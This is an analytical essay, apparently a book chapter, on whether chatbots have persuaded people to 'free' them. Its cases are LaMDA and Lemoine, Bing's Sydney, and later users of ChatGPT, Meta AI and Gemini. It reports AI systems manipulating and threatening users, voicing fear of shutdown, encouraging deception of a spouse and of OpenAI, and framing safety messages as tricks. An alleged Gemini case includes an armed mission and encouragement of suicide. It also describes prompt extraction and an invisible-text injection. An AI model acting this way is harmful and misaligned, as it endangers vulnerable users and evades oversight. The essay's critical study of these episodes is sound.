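LaMDA first introduces itself as a friendly and helpful language model. In his fourth message, Lemoine says he assumes it would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and asks whether that is true. LaMDA answers "Absolutely" and says it wants everybody to know it is a person. Lemoine had asked only whether LaMDA wanted people to know it was sentient, so even a plain "no" would have suggested that it was sentient but wanted to keep that private.

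Lemoine also takes sentience for granted in many of his later questions. He asks what they could discuss to "show off your version of sentience", and which topics would help convince people. He tells LaMDA that the purpose of the conversation is to convince more engineers that it is a person. Dazed, a culture magazine, suggested that LaMDA might just be saying what Lemoine wanted to hear.

Lemoine does ask some sceptical questions. He wonders whether he is just projecting, and asks why LaMDA tells stories about things it cannot have done, such as being in a classroom. LaMDA answers that it is trying to empathise. When he asks how he can tell that its feelings are real, it says that its code contains variables that keep track of its emotions. Lemoine corrects this, explaining that it is a neural network with billions of weights, in which nobody knows how to find a feeling, but he doesn't take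 the false answer as a reason to doubt the others. LaMDA also says that it sometimes goes days without talking to anyone and gets lonely. In its next answer, it says that it does not have the kind of separation that makes humans lonely. Lemoine only asks why it uses the same word as humans.

The interview was also tidier than the conversations it came from. In the internal memo, *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, Lemoine explains that he and his collaborator shortened the nine conversations, changed the order of some exchanges and joined some replies that LaMDA had given in pieces. They kept the wording of LaMDA's replies but rewrote some of their own prompts. Eighteen prompts are labelled "edited", including the one that led LaMDA to declare that it was a person, so the interview does not show exactly what Lemoine asked. The memo linked to the full logs for colleagues who wanted to check. The introduction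 to the public version (Lemoine, 2022) mentions the merged sessions and the edited prompts but not the changed order.

The interview's changed order matters because Lemoine was impressed by LaMDA's coherence, and some of the coherence in the interview came from its two human editors. Lemoine later dismissed GPT-3, an earlier language model from OpenAI, partly because it could not stay consistent through a single conversation.

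The interview's best-known passage is about being switched off. Lemoine asks what LaMDA is afraid of, and it answers that it has "a very deep fear of being turned off". He asks whether that would be something like death, and LaMDA replies that it would be "exactly like death". Lemoine introduced the comparison with death, but LaMDA mentioned the fear in reply to an open question. This is the closest LaMDA comes in the interview to defending its own existence, but it does not ask him to prevent a shutdown and never mentions leaving Google's computers.

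An exchange about consent leads Lemoine to make LaMDA a promise. LaMDA asks whether it would be an ethical issue to read "how you're feeling from your neural activations", apparently meaning his. He says it would be without his consent, and asks whether LaMDA would mind if someone read its own. LaMDA says that it accepts research meant to improve it but objects to people using it to learn about humans, unless that is only a by-product. It also says that it does not want to be "an expendable tool" and worries that somebody will use it anyway. Lemoine reassures it that his colleagues will treat it well once they understand that it is a person. At LaMDA's request, he promises to do everything he can to make sure that others treat it well. LaMDA replies that it likes and trusts him.

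A skilled human manipulator might likewise confide a fear, ask for a commitment and reward it with affection. But LaMDA asked for the promise only after Lemoine had offered the reassurance. The collaborator also introduced the idea of finding supporters, by comparing LaMDA to Johnny 5, a film robot who struggles to convince people that he is sentient but finds friends who believe him. Later in the interview, LaMDA says it needs more of Johnny 5's friends and asks whether they can find someone like that, which sounds like an attempt to recruit supporters.

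### Other roles, other answers

LaMDA played other characters just as readily. Lemoine complained that it produced a racist stereotype when asked for an impression of a Black man from Georgia (Fortune, 2022). The technology writer Max Read pointed out that Google's paper on LaMDA shows it speaking as Mount Everest. In his view, Lemoine had been talking to LaMDA in the role of "a sentient artificial intelligence", and had no more reason to believe it was sentient than to believe it was a mountain.

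When the Post reporter Nitasha Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no and called itself "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine's explanation, according to Gorr in *AI & Human Interaction*, was that Tiku had never treated LaMDA as a person, so it had become what she wanted it to be. Google, too, said that LaMDA responded very well to leading questions.

Lemoine's explanation is plausible, but it undermines his own evidence. If LaMDA takes its description of itself from the person asking, its "Absolutely" to Lemoine is no better evidence than its "No" to Tiku. The memo comes close to this point when it states that LaMDA's personas can differ from one conversation to the next, though some properties seem stable. It describes this as potentially one of the most important findings, but the interview omits it so that the text reads well.

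The denial also counts against the idea that LaMDA was pursuing a goal. A system that wanted recognition would have had good reason to seek it from a reporter for a national newspaper. LaMDA might have been hiding its ambitions from her, but nothing in the episode suggests this, and a theory that treats both confessions and denials as signs of ambition cannot be tested.

### The lawyer, Congress and the leak

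Lemoine did more for LaMDA than argue. Some of what he reports has no support except his own word.

| Event | Support | Google's position |
|---|---|---|
| Lemoine introduced LaMDA to a lawyer | His account, and in part Google's | He tried to hire a lawyer to represent it |
| LaMDA asked for the lawyer and chose to retain him | His word alone | It rejects the claim that LaMDA is sentient |
| The lawyer began filings and Google sent a cease-and-desist letter | His word alone | It denies sending a letter |
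| He spoke to members of the House Judiciary Committee about Google's conduct | Google's account | It gave this as one reason for his leave |
| He published the confidential interview | The published text and his own account | It dismissed him for breaches that included data security |

Lemoine insisted that hiring a lawyer was LaMDA's idea. In *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022), he said that he invited a lawyer to his house, where LaMDA talked to the lawyer and decided to retain him, and that he was "just the catalyst". He described the lawyer as a small-time civil rights attorney who backed off when major firms threatened him. It is unclear who, if anyone, was paying the lawyer.

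The published interview contains no request for a lawyer. If LaMDA did make one, it was LaMDA's only request in the episode for a specific action outside the conversation, so the messages that led up to it are important. A language model that has been discussing its rights with a sympathetic user may well produce such a request as a continuation of the conversation. Lemoine acted on the idea, whatever LaMDA's part in it. He later told Mind Matters News that LaMDA "doesn't have legs" and might have written to a lawyer itself if Google had let it send email.

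Lemoine said he published the interview because he believed the public should have a say in what kinds of intelligent entities companies create, and Google should not decide alone. This reason had less to do with LaMDA's wishes, and someone who had never promised LaMDA anything could share it. His quarrel with Google over religion gave him another possible motive, so his actions that summer may not all have been effects of LaMDA's text.

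### Lemoine as a gatekeeper

Lemoine could talk to LaMDA, show it to other people and copy out what it wrote, but unlike the gatekeeper in the AI-box experiment, he could not release it. He could not move it off Google's computers, and he says he never had access to the parts of the system that would show what it was doing when it claimed to meditate. He released a transcript, and Google stopped him from doing more by rejecting his argument, then taking away his access and finally dismissing him.

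Lemoine had not resolved to refuse anything, either. His job was to look for prejudice in LaMDA's answers, and he came back to LaMDA out of curiosity. He had loved science fiction about robots since childhood and believed that souls might exist in unexpected places. McFadzean, one of the gatekeepers in Yudkowsky's early games, had said beforehand that he could not imagine what would persuade him. Lemoine never took a position like that, so his change of mind is little evidence of whether text can persuade someone who has.

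Lemoine's manager most resembles a resolute gatekeeper in this episode. In the June post that AI and Faith quotes, Lemoine complained that she did not believe programs could be people and was never going to change her mind. As far as anyone knows, she never did. But there is no sign that she spent months talking with LaMDA, as he had, so this is weak evidence that she could have withstood such conversations.

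Still, Lemoine took real risks for a machine after reading its text and lost his job as a result, whereas the gatekeepers in the games lost small sums. LaMDA was also far below human ability in most respects, which suggests that a machine doesn't need extraordinary intelligence to win a person's loyalty. Lemoine's training did not protect him, and Gorr argues that neural networks are so hard to interpret that even experts can fall for the illusion of a mind.

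Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that nobody except Lemoine had claimed it seemed to be alive. This may slightly understate LaMDA's appeal, since Lemoine's collaborator co-wrote the memo and told LaMDA that it had "a magnificent mind". Persuading even one person among hundreds would matter if each of them could release the system alone, though believing that a machine is sentient is very different from releasing it.

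### Persuading without aiming to

In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) count the episode as a case of AI persuasion. They define this as a process in which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intends it. They write that Google had not meant LaMDA to convince anybody that it was sentient, but that LaMDA "did manage to inadvertently persuade Lemoine".

A system aims to persuade if it chooses what it writes for its effect on someone's beliefs. It will argue for the same conclusion with different people and try another approach when one fails. A system can also change minds as a side effect of something else, such as producing the reply that best fits the conversation. The two can look identical in a single transcript, so telling them apart requires comparing conversations. LaMDA argued for its personhood with Lemoine but denied it to Tiku, which fits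 persuasion as a side effect much better.

Other commentators put more of the responsibility on Lemoine. Read thought that he and LaMDA were in effect "co-writing a hackneyed science fiction story", since both had absorbed the same tales of machines becoming sentient. London Review of Books' *The Gospel according to LaMDA* notes that he repeatedly asked LaMDA to show off its sentience while maintaining elsewhere that belief in it had to rest on faith. Lemoine said his belief was religious, not scientific. On this view, he persuaded himself and mistook LaMDA's sycophantic agreement for independent confirmation.

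Lemoine's own account gives some support to the view that LaMDA did more than echo him. He was unimpressed by GPT-3, so not just any fluent program would have convinced him. He also says that LaMDA surprised him, for example by claiming to meditate and by saying that it wanted to study with the Dalai Lama. According to Fortune, it changed his mind about Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics, under which a robot must protect itself unless that conflicts with obeying or protecting people. The published interview does not include the logs of those earlier conversations, from which readers could check who raised each subject first. Most likely, both readings are partly right. Lemoine already had the hypothesis and strongly wanted to explore it, but he might have lost interest without months of articulate agreement from LaMDA.

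In 2023, after Lemoine had lost access to LaMDA, Futurism found that he still thought some AI systems were sentient. By then he was also warning about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as *The fired Google engineer who thought its A.I. could be sentient* (Bove, 2023) reported. Other users later came to similar beliefs.

A gatekeeper who becomes convinced that an AI is a suffering person could in principle free it even if the AI has no plan to escape. But a system that follows its user's lead is poorly suited to overcoming resistance. LaMDA played a person for Lemoine, who expected one, but denied being one when Tiku asked a neutral question. It might well have agreed with a gatekeeper who was determined from the start to keep it in its box.

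## Bing's Sydney persona, 2023

Unlike LaMDA, which mostly went along with what people told it about itself, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023 often disagreed. It argued with users, threatened a few of them, and spent much of an evening trying to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. He refused, but some people who used the chatbot or read its conversations online took its side.

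### A narrow way out and a wide way in

Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and gradually let in people from a waiting list. The chatbot ran on an OpenAI language model that Microsoft described as more powerful than the one behind ChatGPT. Microsoft's instructions to the model used its internal codename, Sydney, and told it to keep the name secret, but within days several users got it to print the instructions. One of them, a student called Marvin von Hagen, did this by claiming to be a developer at OpenAI. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) reprinted von Hagen's copy in *Bing*, a blog post from the following week. The instructions limit Sydney's actions to the chat box and allow up to three web searches for each reply.

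Bing could write only to its user, but it could read the live web, including posts about it from the day before. Chalmers wanted to keep a boxed system from learning about its observers, whereas Bing could look them up by name. Searching also gave it a crude memory. Each conversation started blank, but Bing could find the strangest earlier ones because users had posted them online. According to The Week's *Microsoft's AI chatbot is saying it wants to be human*, it complained to Associated Press journalists about earlier coverage of its mistakes and threatened to expose the reporter for spreading falsehoods.

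Bing also had no gatekeeper. Microsoft had connected it to the web before any outside user talked to it, and those users could not give it more access. The episode can therefore show whether Bing's text swayed people who resisted it, but not whether any of them would have let a confined AI out.

### Two hours with Kevin Roose

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to Bing for about two hours on the night of 14 February. The newspaper published the 10,000-word transcript two days later. In a podcast interview with The Ringer (2023), he said he had seen screenshots of other people's odd conversations and wanted to test the chatbot's boundaries himself. He began by asking which abilities it wished it had, and they then discussed the limitations it complained about. Then he described Carl Jung's idea of the shadow self, the part of a person that holds repressed desires,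 and asked about Bing's.

Bing first answered hypothetically, writing that if it had a shadow self, it would feel tired of being confined to chat mode, as Fox News reported. It then expressed a wish to be free and escape the chatbox, according to Fortune (2023), and described stealing nuclear secrets and releasing a deadly virus. Bove also quotes it as saying that the shadow self might manipulate users into doing things that are "illegal, immoral, or dangerous".

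This is a much plainer wish for release than anything in LaMDA's interview. But Roose had asked about repressed desires, and a wish to break out is an obvious one to attribute to a chatbot. As far as the reports show, Sydney never asked him to do anything about its confinement.

The declaration of love is harder to trace to Roose's questions. The chatbot told him that its name was Sydney and that it loved him, and it pressed him to say he loved it too. Mind Matters' *Love at First Click?* (2023) quotes his complaint that it kept this up for much of the next hour despite his efforts to deflect it. When he said that he was happily married, it contradicted him, saying that he and his wife did not love each other. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of such exchanges, includes the chatbot's remark that the couple had "just had a boring Valentine's Day dinner together". Roose had made his wife's favourite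 French onion soup that evening. Sydney presumably knew of the dinner only from Roose, and it could not have known whether the dinner was dull.

WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* recounts that Roose also tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake. Bing gave him a detailed list of things to consider, then wrote that it just wanted to love him and have him love it back. He finally gave up and ended the chat.

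Roose did not leave his wife or declare love for Sydney, as it had pressed him to, but the conversation disturbed him enough that he had trouble sleeping. It also changed his mind about the models themselves. In the article quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *NYT’s Kevin Roose receives disturbing chat from Bing ChatGPT; Microsoft announces changes* (2023), he wrote that he no longer thought factual errors were their biggest problem and worried instead that they would learn to influence people.

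Sycophancy does not explain this behaviour, since a sycophantic model would have spoken well of his marriage. The fourth part of the box claim requires a system to raise the subject itself, continue after a refusal, and change its approach. Sydney did the first two but showed little sign of the third, repeating roughly the same appeal even though it was plainly failing.

Sydney's failure to persuade Roose is also weak evidence about how a better persuader would do. Roose was a married reporter who had gone looking for strange behaviour, and Sydney was urging him to leave his wife for it. He could also close the window at any time, whereas the gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's game has to keep talking until the time is up.

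### Threats to a student

Von Hagen tweeted Sydney's instructions on 9 February. Five days later he asked Bing what it knew about him and what it honestly thought of him. He also asked which was more important, protecting its rules from him or not harming him.

Bing searched the web for his name and then described him as a student in Munich who had 503 Twitter followers and had recently tweeted about its rules. It called him a potential threat and wrote that its rules were more important than not harming him, though it would not harm him unless he harmed it first. It asked him not to hack it again and said it would report him to the authorities if he did.

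Most of the reply can be traced to known sources, although it looks like self-defence. Von Hagen introduced the choice between the rules and his safety, and the personal details came from the searches. Bing's description of its rules as "confidential and permanent" comes from its instructions. So does the passage after the threat about handling harmful requests, which is unrelated to von Hagen. Bing had no means of reporting him. If the threat was meant to keep him quiet, it failed immediately, because he posted the reply on Twitter.

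TweakTown's *Microsoft 'neutered' Bing Chat after its AI threatened to carry out revenge* describes a nastier threat, to publish a user's personal information and ruin their reputation. Bing could not have carried out this threat from a chat box either, but a user who didn't know that might have taken it seriously.

Willison's post includes two more conversations, both from the forum site Reddit, in which Bing asked the user for something.

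| Person | What came before | What Bing asked for | What the person did | What they could release | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Roose | Questions about its limits and its shadow self | His love, and that he leave his wife | Refused and wrote about it | Only a transcript | He ended the chat |
| Marvin von Hagen | He tweeted its instructions, then asked if it would put them before his safety | That he stop hacking it | Posted the reply | Only a transcript | Bing had no means to act on the threat |
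| Curious_Evolver, on Reddit | He or she insisted that the year was 2023, not 2022 | An admission of error and an apology | Posted the argument | Only a transcript | Bing could threaten only to end the chat |
| yaosio, on Reddit | He or she pointed out that Bing had no record of their last chat | Help in remembering | Told Bing that its design ruled this out | Only a transcript | No user could give Bing a memory |

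None of these people is known to have complied with Bing's demands. But users posted conversations because they were startling or funny, and someone who simply apologised to Bing would have had less reason to post the exchange. Willison, in the 2024 talk *Notes from Bing Chat*, calls the episode "Our First Encounter With Manipulative AI", which describes Bing's attempts at manipulation better than their known results.

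### Long sessions, thin training and science fiction

Microsoft's first response was mild. On 14 February, a spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that the company expected mistakes during a preview. The next day, Microsoft published a review of the first week. Search Engine Journal reported Microsoft's findings that 71% of users had given Bing's answers a thumbs up, but that the chatbot could become repetitive and unhelpful in sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft added that users could "provoke" it into such replies.

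On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, which announced the caps, explained that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Gizmodo's *Sydney, We Barely Knew You* reported that Bing also began ending chats when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney. According to My TechDecisions, Microsoft raised the caps to six turns per session and 60 per day on 21 February, and by early June they were 30 and 300.

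Willison suggested that the confusion may have arisen because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long conversation could push Microsoft's instructions past that limit. This fits Roose's conversation, in which the declarations of love came late.

Microsoft's explanation that long chats caused the behavior does not fit von Hagen's exchange. Bing's reply to him opens with "Hello, this is Bing", an introduction its instructions reserve for the start of a conversation, so the threat probably came in Bing's first reply. The exchange with yaosio was short too: Bing was lamenting its lost memories by the user's third message. The caps on chat length did not cleanly test the explanation either, because Microsoft stopped Bing from discussing itself at about the same time, and either change could have made Sydney disappear.

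Willison also suspected that Bing behaved badly because Microsoft had skipped a training step that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, in which people picked out the model's best answers. ChatGPT used similar technology and had produced nothing comparable since its release in November. He guessed that Microsoft had relied instead on written instructions, one of which asked for replies that were "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". He was inferring this from the leaked instructions and did not know how Microsoft had trained the model.

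Neither confusion nor poor training explains the content of Bing's replies, since either could just as well have produced dull nonsense. Willison thought the model had absorbed too much bad science fiction, and Jerz's Literacy Weblog, a university-hosted blog, also attributed the plot twists in Roose's transcript to stories in the training text. All three explanations are compatible. The model learned the roles of jealous lover and captive machine from fiction, weak training did little to suppress them, and a long or leading conversation brought them out.

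Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, put much of the blame on users, who he said had made a game of provoking the chatbot. That is fair for the shadow self exchange and von Hagen's question, but much less so for Curious_Evolver, who only wanted to know where a film was showing.

Roose found Microsoft surprised when he described his conversation to the company, and Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft executive quoted in an NPR report republished by WHYY, said that laboratory testing can find only so much. But Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, reported that Sydney had rattled test users months before the launch, so Bing did not learn its hostility only from reading about itself in February.

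### How serious was Free Sydney?

Some users were upset when the persona disappeared. *AI Roundup 003* describes Reddit's Bing forum as full of angry posts accusing Microsoft of "lobotomizing" the chatbot, many with the hashtag #FreeSydney. One fan quoted by Document Journal (2023) compared the restrictions to cutting off the legs of a toddler trying to walk.

The hashtag sounds more radical than most of the messages under it. In the posts collected by PiunikaWeb (2023), one user jokes that Sydney "was a good Bing", echoing the chatbot's phrase from the argument about the year. Another complains that the limits have made the product much less usable. A third reports that, just before they reached the daily limit, Sydney wrote a story about feeling trapped.

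*#FreeSydney* (2023), a petition with 1,661 signatures in May 2026, is milder still. It calls Sydney a childlike "weirdo" that has trouble following instructions, says Microsoft had understandable reasons for gutting it, and asks only that the company preserve a version for the sake of internet and AI history. The petition dates from 15 February, two days before the caps, so its author was either objecting to an earlier change or revised the text later. Other people petitioned Microsoft to shut the chatbot down.

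People continued to recreate the Sydney persona. In April 2023 Cristiano Giardina launched Bring Sydney Back, a website with invisible text that made Bing resume the persona when it read the page. The site also demonstrated a security hole, so it is not simply evidence of devotion to Sydney. In August 2024 another enthusiast got Meta's Llama 3.1 model to imitate Sydney and produce a rant about Roose.

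Nobody claims in the petition or these posts that Sydney persuaded anyone to support it. The writers mostly missed an entertaining product or disliked what Microsoft had done to it. The user with the story about feeling trapped comes closest to claiming this, but doesn't say whether the story changed their mind or whether they had asked for it. Some people did come to believe that Sydney was sentient, according to *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, a Washington Post report reprinted in The Day. One heavy user who had discussed the nature of existence with Bing at length wrote that AI was conscious and deserved rights. Those conversations may well have contributed to the belief, but the user presented it as their own conclusion.

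When Microsoft began to loosen the caps, it said that many users had asked for longer chats. Their requests won them only one more turn per session. This pressure came largely from customers who wanted a better product, unlike the movement to free the AI in Hippke and Learned's scenario.

Lemoine had sympathised with LaMDA after months of talking to it himself. He had not used Bing when he told Newsweek readers that it "might be sentient", and was relying on what he had seen online. Other onlookers also found the transcripts compelling. The novelist Mary Gaitskill had wondered why anyone would want to read a conversation with a chatbot until she came across Roose's. Readers saw Bing's complaints about its confinement without being the target of its unwanted advances for an hour, which may have made sympathy easier. But the transcript also reached a very large audience, so some readers could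 have sympathised with Bing even if most reacted as Roose did.

A few people went beyond sympathizing with Bing and thought they had found a way to help it break free of its restrictions, according to reader tips mentioned by the technology site Ars Technica in an article excerpted in Jerz's Literacy Weblog's *Microsoft limits long conversations to address “concerns being raised”*. Ars Technica did not report whether Bing had asked for their help or they had offered it. It concluded that Bing had made up the supposed escape routes.

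## People who tried to free a chatbot

Sydney's fans mostly wanted Microsoft to restore a product. A few people have since gone much further. One man built a computer in his basement to house a chatbot, and another, according to a lawsuit, went armed to a storage site to get a body for one. An earlier case involved a man who knew the arguments about boxed AI well, though he used no equipment and did not travel.

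### An engineer and a character called Charlotte

In January 2023 a software engineer published an essay about falling in love with a chatbot character over several days. He had studied AI safety for a few years and believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do nearly any intellectual work a human can, was the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He had considered language models "stupid autocompletes" and thought Lemoine had gone crazy. He wrote that by the end, if the character had been a real AGI, he might have been "helpless to resist voluntarily letting it out of the box".

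He made the character on Character.AI, whose founders had worked on LaMDA. His one-line description called it Charlotte, an AGI designed to provide the ultimate girlfriend experience. He expected crude flattery that would soon bore him, but Charlotte discussed philosophy with him and answered his sarcasm with sarcasm. He talked to it for hours without a break, missed it when he stopped, and came to prefer its company to that of almost anyone he knew.

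His technical knowledge did not protect him, because he found a theory that was consistent with it. He knew Charlotte was only a character running on a machine, but he decided that a human personality is likewise a story that brain cells continually produce. After that, reminding himself how the program worked made no difference.

Charlotte then asked whether it was ethical to keep it imprisoned for his entertainment. He tried to change the subject, but Charlotte returned to the question several times. It stopped asking after he told it that he had no access to its code or its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). But he felt guilty and began planning to study language models, build one with a better memory, and train it on his saved conversations to bring the character back. He also imagined putting Charlotte in charge of an AGI if he ever helped create one.

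The attachment ended when he restarted the conversation with the same one-line description. This time Charlotte talked like an escort with many clients and said it had found a potent way to manipulate human minds. After some coaxing, it added that its goal was a world order of AI supremacy. He recognised this as a plot from popular fiction, but its coldness brought him to his senses. He told Charlotte that it was not an AGI and proved it with an arithmetic problem that it got wrong. Charlotte then warned him that people often form unhealthy attachments to AI partners.

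Charlotte pressed him about its captivity after he had deflected the question, which LaMDA never did in the published interview. That is some evidence for the fourth part of the box claim, which requires the AI to want release and work for it. But the same model, given the same description, played a wronged prisoner, a cynical manipulator and a concerned friend within a short time, so it is hard to believe it had a steady aim.

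The engineer also differed from a gatekeeper who has resolved to refuse. He had asked for a girlfriend, and he could regenerate any reply he disliked. One reader of the essay accused him of changing the subject, as Lemoine had done, whenever Charlotte said something slightly nonsensical. Another answered that the engineer was deceiving himself willingly, for the sake of the experience. He had recently left a relationship and was depressed after a bad year. His remark about the box is a guess about what he would have done. Some gatekeepers in the games were too confident that they would hold out, while the engineer, fresh from an infatuation, may have overestimated how readily he would give in.

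### A computer in the basement

James, a married father in upstate New York who works in technology, went as far as buying hardware to free ChatGPT. He spoke to reporters under his middle name and showed CNN his chat logs. In May 2025 he began discussing the nature and future of AI with ChatGPT. Gold reports in *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion* that James believed he had to feed it their old chats before it could continue where they had left off. He was shocked when it remembered them unaided. OpenAI had expanded ChatGPT's memory, but James did not know this and took the change as a sign of a mind. He remembers thinking, "I need to get you out of here."

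James named the chatbot Eu, from "eunoia", which it had given as its favourite word. By June he was trying to free what he called the digital God from its prison. He spent $900 on equipment, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). ChatGPT advised him what to buy and where, then guided him through the installation as he copied its commands into the machine. He had suggested to his wife that he was building a household voice assistant like Amazon's Alexa, and ChatGPT encouraged the deception, calling it "disarming" and telling him that it "buys us time". He also tried to keep the project secret from OpenAI, although he was discussing it with ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs.

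James called the finished machine "very slightly cool", but it was nothing like the conscious companion he had imagined. He went on believing until he read a New York Times article about Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto. ChatGPT had convinced Brooks that he had invented a new kind of mathematics and found a serious security flaw, and he had spent weeks trying to alert officials. James, who had been absorbed for nine weeks, recognised his own experience about halfway through the article.

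James says he decided to free ChatGPT himself. He now thinks that an earlier conversation about sentient AI started a role-play that he did not recognise as one. In the quoted logs, ChatGPT readily helps with a plan that already existed, but the logs do not show who first suggested it. Still, James gave up more than most of the gatekeepers in the games, since he spent real money and misled his wife for a chatbot that had communicated with him in text.

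OpenAI responded to CNN by listing its safeguards, which include referrals to crisis lines and reminders to take breaks. It has acknowledged that these work less reliably in long conversations.

### A plan to break free from Meta

A woman known as Jane created a chatbot in Meta's AI studio on 8 August 2025 to get help with her mental health, according to TechCrunch's article *How chatbot design choices are fueling AI delusions* (2025). The chatbot told her that she had given it a profound purpose and that it wanted to be as close to alive as it could be with her. It then described a plan to break free and asked for her help.

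In MEXC's retelling, the chatbot portrayed itself as a lonely robot whose chains stood for its "forced neutrality". Lindsey, an expert cited there, thought such behaviour was often role-playing inherited from science fiction. Meta's safety measures sometimes interrupted the conversation, for example when Jane asked about self-harm. The chatbot then dismissed the interruption as a trick by Meta's developers to keep it from telling her the truth. Jane is not known to have helped it with its plan, so the case is better evidence of what a chatbot will ask for than of how people will respond.

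### The lawsuit over Gemini

The most serious case is also the most disputed. On 4 March 2026, Joel Gavalas sued Google over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, who had killed himself the previous October. Joel blames Gemini, Google's chatbot, and his complaint quotes from Jonathan's conversations with it but does not include full transcripts.

Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* gives the family's account, in which Jonathan Gavalas started using Google's Gemini in August 2025 to ask about video games, shopping and travel. On 12 August he began using a voice mode that responds to emotion in the speaker's voice. The next day Google introduced memory of past conversations, and two days later he upgraded to a more capable model on a $250-a-month plan. The family's lawyers say that the chatbot then adopted a romantic persona he had not asked for. The complaint, quoted in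 ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*, alleges that Gemini convinced him that it was a sentient superintelligence and that he "had been chosen to lead a war to 'free' it". It allegedly also told him that his father was a foreign intelligence asset.

The complaint says that in late September Gemini sent him to a storage site near Miami's airport to intercept a truck supposedly carrying a humanoid robot that would serve as the chatbot's body. He was to leave no witnesses, and he went armed. "Luckily, no truck arrived," the lawyers wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. On 1 October he returned for another supposed body, a medical mannequin, but failed to get into the room. According to the complaint, Gemini then encouraged him to end his life so that they could be together.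 He died the next day.

Google expressed its sympathy to the family and said that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or self-harm. It conceded that its models "are not perfect", in a statement quoted by O'Brien (2026) in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*. Google described the conversation as fantasy role-play in which Gemini had made clear that it was an AI and had referred Gavalas to a crisis line many times. According to the complaint, when Gavalas asked whether this was role-play, Gemini told him that it was not. Both sides may be describing parts of the same record. Engadget's *Gemini encouraged a man to commit suicide* reports that the Wall Street Journal reviewed chat transcripts in which Gemini several times told him that it was an AI engaged in role-play, then resumed the story.

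Google has asked the court to dismiss the case. In a filing summarised in MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026), it argues that words exchanged with a general-purpose AI cannot be the kind of "hazard" that supports such a claim, and that the First Amendment protects the use of tools like Gemini. As of July 2026, no trial had tested the family's account.

If the account is accurate, Gemini brought up the idea of being freed and proposed a second plan when the first one failed. No other chatbot in these cases comes as close to satisfying the fourth part of the box claim. But the family's lawyers chose the excerpts, and only the full transcripts could show how the idea of rescue arose. The second plan is also not strong evidence of a goal, because a failed mission in an adventure story normally leads to another, and a model that was merely continuing the story would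 have produced one too.

### A meeting on the beach

Micky Small, a screenwriter in southern California, also travelled twice to places a chatbot had named, but neither trip was for the chatbot's benefit. *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026) reports that she was using ChatGPT for her writing in spring 2025 when it told her it had been with her through past lives. Small already believed in past lives, but she says she never asked for role-play. The chatbot, which called itself Solara, promised she would meet her soulmate at a particular beach at sunset on 27 April, and described what the woman would be wearing.

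Small dressed up and went, but nobody came. ChatGPT apologised in its ordinary voice for misleading her, then switched back to Solara and said the soulmate was not ready. Four weeks later she waited at a Los Angeles bookshop at 3.14 pm, the time it had given her. When nobody came there either, she stopped believing it.

In both Small's account and the Gavalas complaint, a persona the user says they did not request sends them to a real place to meet someone or something that does not exist, then explains the failure away and sends them out again. But Small's story was about love between two women, with the chatbot as a go-between, and contained no captive machine. A user more interested in AI than in past lives might well have got a plea for rescue from the same process, so the pleas of other chatbots are poor evidence that the underlying models were trying to get out.

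### How a long conversation builds a shared story

If the user and the model have treated the model as a prisoner for a hundred pages, its next reply will probably continue in the same way, and the user will build on that reply. James came up with the Alexa story and ChatGPT explained why it was clever. Together they built a conspiracy that neither had set out in full.

Asking the chatbot whether the story is true therefore works badly. Brooks asked ChatGPT for "reality checks" several times, and it kept answering that the discoveries were real. The question had become part of the story, and "yes" was the answer that fit. He then took the claims to Gemini, which had no part in those weeks of conversation, and it eventually replied that they were impossible. The engineer found Charlotte different as soon as he started a new conversation. Since Gemini helped Brooks out of one delusion and is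 accused of drawing Gavalas into another, what has already been said in a conversation may matter more than which company made the model.

A chatbot that remembers earlier sessions can continue a story the next day without the user having to revive it. James's belief took hold when ChatGPT began to remember earlier sessions, and according to the complaint, Gavalas's decline began in the days after Gemini did, although two cases cannot show that memory was the cause. *Delusions by design?*, a paper that MEXC also cites, warns that personal callbacks can heighten delusions of reference (the belief that ordinary events carry messages meant for oneself) and of persecution (the belief that others are plotting against oneself).

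Role-play can also incorporate the warnings meant to interrupt it. Jane's chatbot presented Meta's safety messages as further proof of its captivity. Gemini reportedly broke character to refer Gavalas to a crisis line, then resumed the scenario. ChatGPT apologized plainly to Small, then made excuses as Solara. In all three cases the safeguard worked briefly, but the model could still continue the story.

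The story takes its direction from the chatbot's sycophancy, and people tend to like agreement even when it does them no good. In a study reported by WYSU (2026), a brief exchange with an affirming AI made people 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair a quarrel, yet they trusted it more than an AI that told them they might be wrong.

Simple agreement explains only part of the chatbots' behavior, though. When Brooks objected early on that he had not finished high school and could hardly be making mathematical discoveries, ChatGPT replied that his background gave him a unique perspective, which contradicted him but flattered him more. Small similarly concluded that the chatbot had reflected what she wanted to hear and then expanded on it.

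Long hours with a chatbot also leave less time for people who might object. Small talked to ChatGPT for more than ten hours a day, and Brooks was barely sleeping or eating. James's friends knew he was excited about an AI project but not how deeply he had been drawn in. He later described ChatGPT as a "frictionless" environment and said he valued his support group because its members disagree with him and take time to answer.

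### Were these people already vulnerable?

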